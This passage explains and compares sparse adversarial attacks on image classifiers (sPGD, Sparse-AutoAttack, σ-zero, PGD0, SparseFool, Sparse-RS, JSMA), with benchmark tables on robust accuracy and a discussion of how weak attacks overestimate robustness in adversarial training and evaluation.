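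The gradient of a pixel's score is proportional to the derivative of the loss times the proposed change, summed over the three colours. A pixel's score therefore rises little if the pixel can barely change, even when the derivative is large. For the linear classifier with weights 3, 2 and 1 and available ranges 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the products are 0.3, 1.6 and 0.9 if all proposed changes are at their limits. With equal starting scores and k = 2, the attack chooses the second and third pixels, which are the best pair.

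The proposed changes start at random values, however, and sPGD has two ways of updating them. The projected version uses the true gradient, which is zero for every pixel outside the mask, so it improves only the colours of the pixels it is already changing. Suppose the first two pixels are in the mask and the third has a random proposed change of 0.1. The third pixel's product stays at 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, below the first pixel's 0.3, so its score doesn't catch up. The unprojected version multiplies the gradient by a smooth function of the scores instead of by the mask, so it also improves the colours of unused pixels. The third pixel's proposed change and its product both grow to 0.9. Zhong and Liu found that the two versions succeed on different images. The projected version is better at refining a promising set of pixels, and the unprojected version is better at finding new sets.

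To escape local maxima, sPGD also assigns new random scores to all pixels if the attack has not succeeded and the mask has stayed the same for three iterations.

Sparse-AutoAttack (sAA) combines the unprojected version, the projected version and Sparse-RS. It runs them in that order for up to 10,000 iterations each, and tries each attack only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Zhong and Liu compared it with other attacks on the whole CIFAR-10 test set, with a limit of 20 changed pixels. They ran every attack for 10,000 iterations or until its results stopped improving. The table shows robust accuracy for four of their ResNet-18 models.

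| Training | Accuracy without attack | SparseFool | PGD0 | Sparse-RS | sPGD, projected | sPGD, unprojected | sAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 17.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| l-infinity | 84.6% | 54.5% | 21.4% | 8.5% | 9.1% | 14.6% | 6.7% |
| l2 | 89.8% | 55.0% | 17.2% | 10.5% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| l1 | 80.7% | 65.4% | 39.8% | 25.0% | 17.9% | 18.8% | 16.9% |

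PGD0 is almost as strong as sAA on the ordinary network. But on all ten models trained against l-infinity, l2 or l1 attacks, the robust accuracy measured with PGD0 was 1.8 to 4.8 times as high as with sAA. The runs were long, so more iterations are unlikely to close the gap.

PGD0 and SparseFool can still give some idea of which of these ten models are more robust. The rank correlation with sAA is 0.70 for PGD0 and 0.85 for SparseFool, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Ten models are too few to show that SparseFool ranks models more accurately, and it badly misranked the MNIST models from Croce and Hein.

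### σ-zero: a count with a usable gradient

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, address a different obstacle, which is that the l0 count has no useful derivative. They replace it with a smooth approximation. If δᵢ is the change to value i, the approximate count is

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

In the approximate count, a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09, a change of 0.1 as 0.91, and a change of 0.5 as almost 1. The count's gradient pushes small changes back towards zero and has little effect on large ones.

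The attack minimises this count, divided by the number of values in the image, plus a loss that is positive while the network is correct and zero once it makes an error. As a result, it first looks for an error and then tries to cause one with fewer changes. If the image returns to the correct class, the loss becomes positive again. In each of its 1,000 iterations, it does the following:

1. Compute the gradient and scale it so that its largest entry has size 1.
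2. Take a step and clip the values to the valid range.
3. Reset every value that has changed by less than a threshold τ, which starts at 0.3.
4. Raise τ slightly if the network is wrong, and lower it if the network is right.

The attack saves the successful image with the fewest changes. The threshold is essential because the smooth count alone left small changes in every value of the image.

On the five-pixel linear classifier from the worked example, σ-zero's first step would move pixels a to e by 0.1, 0.6, 0.4, −0.5 and 0.2. Pixel a has the steepest derivative, but it can move only 0.1 before it turns white. σ-zero resets changes smaller than the threshold of 0.3, so it undoes the changes to a and e. The remaining changes to b, c and d raise the lead from −3 to 0.85. The threshold therefore roughly corrects for how far each pixel can move, a correction that SparseFool lacks.

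Cinà and colleagues compared attacks on adversarially trained models, using the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets. The gradient attacks ran for 1,000 iterations, and Sparse-RS used 2,000 network evaluations. The first five numeric columns show the success rate when an attack may change at most 24 colour values, not 24 pixels, and the last two show the median number of values changed.

| Model | SparseFool | PGD0 | Sparse-RS | sPGD, unprojected | σ-zero | SparseFool median | σ-zero median |
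|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-DDN | 6.66% | 73.99% | 79.54% | 82.79% | 83.71% | 469 | 16 |
| MNIST, CNN-Trades | 1.03% | 61.87% | 98.92% | 62.25% | 98.11% | 463 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 18.71% | 38.18% | 72.51% | 66.33% | 77.08% | 3,072 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 19.66% | 32.41% | 59.24% | 64.80% | 75.09% | 3,070 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, l1 (first model) | 20.46% | 22.99% | 30.87% | 36.16% | 38.67% | 3,072 | 32 |
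| CIFAR-10, l1 (second model) | 31.76% | 34.35% | 49.35% | 55.89% | 55.69% | 69 | 20 |

Images that a model already misclassifies count as successes with no pixels changed, so some of SparseFool's successes on CIFAR-10 required no attack. Cinà and colleagues say that only sPGD beat σ-zero, on the second l1 model, but Sparse-RS also slightly beat σ-zero on the second MNIST model.

SparseFool appears to have malfunctioned on CIFAR-10. On three of the four models, the median successful attack changed all or nearly all of the 3,072 colour values, whereas Modas and colleagues reported a median of 25 pixels on their own l-infinity-trained network. A large λ may be responsible, as in the five-pixel example, where λ = 3 made the solver change every pixel.

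SparseFool's success rate also barely rises when it may change more values, which suggests a faulty attack. On the l-infinity CIFAR-10 model, it succeeded on 18.71% of images when it could change 24 values and 18.77% when it could change 50. With no limit it still reached only 56.39%, although an attacker who may change every value can replace the image with one from another class. We can therefore learn very little about the model from a SparseFool result in this setup.

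PGD0 has no such obvious fault. With a budget of 100 values, its success rate rises to between 67% and 89% on the four CIFAR-10 models. But σ-zero exceeds 98% on all four, so PGD0 needs a much larger budget to find the same errors. Cinà and colleagues left PGD0 out of their ImageNet comparison because it requires so much computation.

### Comparing attacks with the best known result

The true minimum number of changes is unknown for most images, so *AttackBench* compares each attack with an "empirical oracle", which takes the smallest number of changes that any tested attack needed for each image. If one attack needs 2, 9 and 4 changes on three images and another needs 5, 3 and 4, the oracle's counts are 2, 3 and 4. An attack close to the oracle rarely misses a solution that another attack finds, but all the attacks may miss a solution with fewer changes.

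Cinà and colleagues report that σ-zero clearly outperformed every competing l0 implementation in that benchmark and came very close to the oracle. The benchmark covered nine further robust models. Cinà is first author of both papers, so an independent replication would be useful.

A fair comparison must also give each attack a similar amount of computation. Cinà and colleagues count each forward or backward pass through the network as one query, so 1,000 iterations of σ-zero or PGD0 use 2,000 queries, as many as 2,000 evaluations in Sparse-RS. This rule favours attacks that converge quickly. Croce and colleagues gave Sparse-RS 10,000 evaluations, and Zhong and Liu found that its results on some models were still improving after that many. Cinà and colleagues repeated their comparison with 2,500 and 5,000 iterations and report that σ-zero remained competitive.

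### Training on sparse attacks

Adversarial training needs an attack that works within a few iterations, which rules out Sparse-RS. When Zhong and Liu trained a model with 20 iterations of Sparse-RS, the model gained almost no robustness. sPGD is much stronger than Sparse-RS below about 1,000 iterations, so they used 20 iterations of sPGD instead. They changed three of its settings for training: the attack picks one of the two gradients at random for each batch of images, may change more pixels than in the later tests, and waits ten iterations before assigning new scores.

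They trained models with PGD0 and with sPGD, using both standard adversarial training and TRADES, a variant that balances accuracy on ordinary images against robustness. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with at most 20 changed pixels.

| Training | Accuracy without attack | SparseFool | PGD0 | sPGD, projected | sPGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | sAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD0, standard | 77.5% | 62.8% | 56.0% | 9.9% | 21.6% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
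| PGD0, TRADES | 90.0% | 85.1% | 61.1% | 27.3% | 37.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| sPGD, standard | 84.5% | 81.2% | 78.0% | 75.9% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| sPGD, TRADES | 89.8% | 88.3% | 86.1% | 84.6% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

The PGD0-trained models kept 56.0% and 61.1% accuracy under PGD0, but only 2.4% and 4.5% under sAA. All ten models trained on l-infinity, l2 or l1 attacks did better under sAA, keeping 4.9% to 16.9%. Training on PGD0 therefore gave less protection against sparse changes than training on attacks that were not designed to be sparse.

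The models trained on sPGD are much more robust than those trained on PGD0, but sPGD being a better attack may not explain the whole difference. Zhong and Liu kept Croce and Hein's original settings for PGD0 (10 iterations and 20 pixels on CIFAR-10), while sPGD had 20 iterations and a larger pixel budget. A fair test would give both attacks the same settings.

The table also shows that sPGD has the same weakness as PGD0. For the model from standard sPGD training, robust accuracy stays above 75% under both versions of sPGD but is 36.2% under Sparse-RS. The sAA figure for that model depends entirely on Sparse-RS.

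Another experiment by Zhong and Liu shows that even sAA can overestimate robustness. They adapted it to change square patches of pixels instead of scattered ones. Two 3 × 3 patches contain at most 18 pixels, so every such attack is also valid under the 20-pixel limit. With two patches, sAA reduced the accuracy of the TRADES model trained on scattered pixels to 46.7%. The model's true robust accuracy at 20 pixels is therefore at most 46.7%, so the ordinary version of sAA, which gave 61.7%, overestimated it by at least 15 percentage points.

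The same comparison gives a larger gap on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. On 500 photographs, a ResNet-34 trained with sPGD kept 61.2% accuracy when sAA could change any 200 pixels, but only 10.0% when sAA was limited to two 10 × 10 patches, which also contain at most 200 pixels. Since the first test also allowed changes confined to such patches, sAA missed most of the successful attacks in that test. This assumes that both experiments used the same trained models, as the matching names and accuracies suggest. Zhong and Liu treat the same results as evidence that robustness does not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of change.

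### Where the three attacks are still useful

Even a weak attack can show that a model is not robust, so PGD0 is useful as a first pass. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network from Zhong and Liu, it left only 0.4% of the test images, about 40 of 10,000, for a stronger attack to check. On their l-infinity-trained ResNet-18, it would leave 2,140 images.

PGD0 is fast only in short runs. In Zhong and Liu's timing test on 1,000 images with a limit of 20 pixels, PGD0 took 750 minutes, compared with 92 for SparseFool, 59 for Sparse-RS and 42 to 45 for each version of sPGD. For long runs, sPGD is faster and stronger than PGD0.

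SparseFool gives a quick estimate of how many pixels an attacker needs to change on an ordinary network. σ-zero solves the same kind of problem with far fewer changes, and it was also faster in tests by Cinà and colleagues, taking 0.73 seconds per image on their l-infinity CIFAR-10 model, compared with 11.31 for SparseFool. σ-zero minimises the number of changed colour values, so anyone who needs pixel counts has to count the changed pixels afterwards, and the result may not be the smallest possible number. Deng and colleagues did not use σ-zero on CIFAR-10 because of this mismatch.

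JSMA is still a simple way to make a model predict a chosen wrong class, and its saliency map shows which pixels the attack relies on. In the forms of sAA and σ-zero tested here, any wrong class counts as a success. Sparse-RS can also target a chosen class, so a study of robustness to targeted attacks does not need JSMA.

Researchers sometimes test or train a network on adversarial images made for another network. This is a weak test for sparse attacks. When Modas and colleagues used SparseFool to make adversarial ImageNet images for one network, the images fooled other networks only 8.2% to 28.2% of the time. Testing a new model therefore requires running the attack on that model. If the model was trained on PGD0 or sPGD, at least one test should use a search that doesn't depend on gradients.
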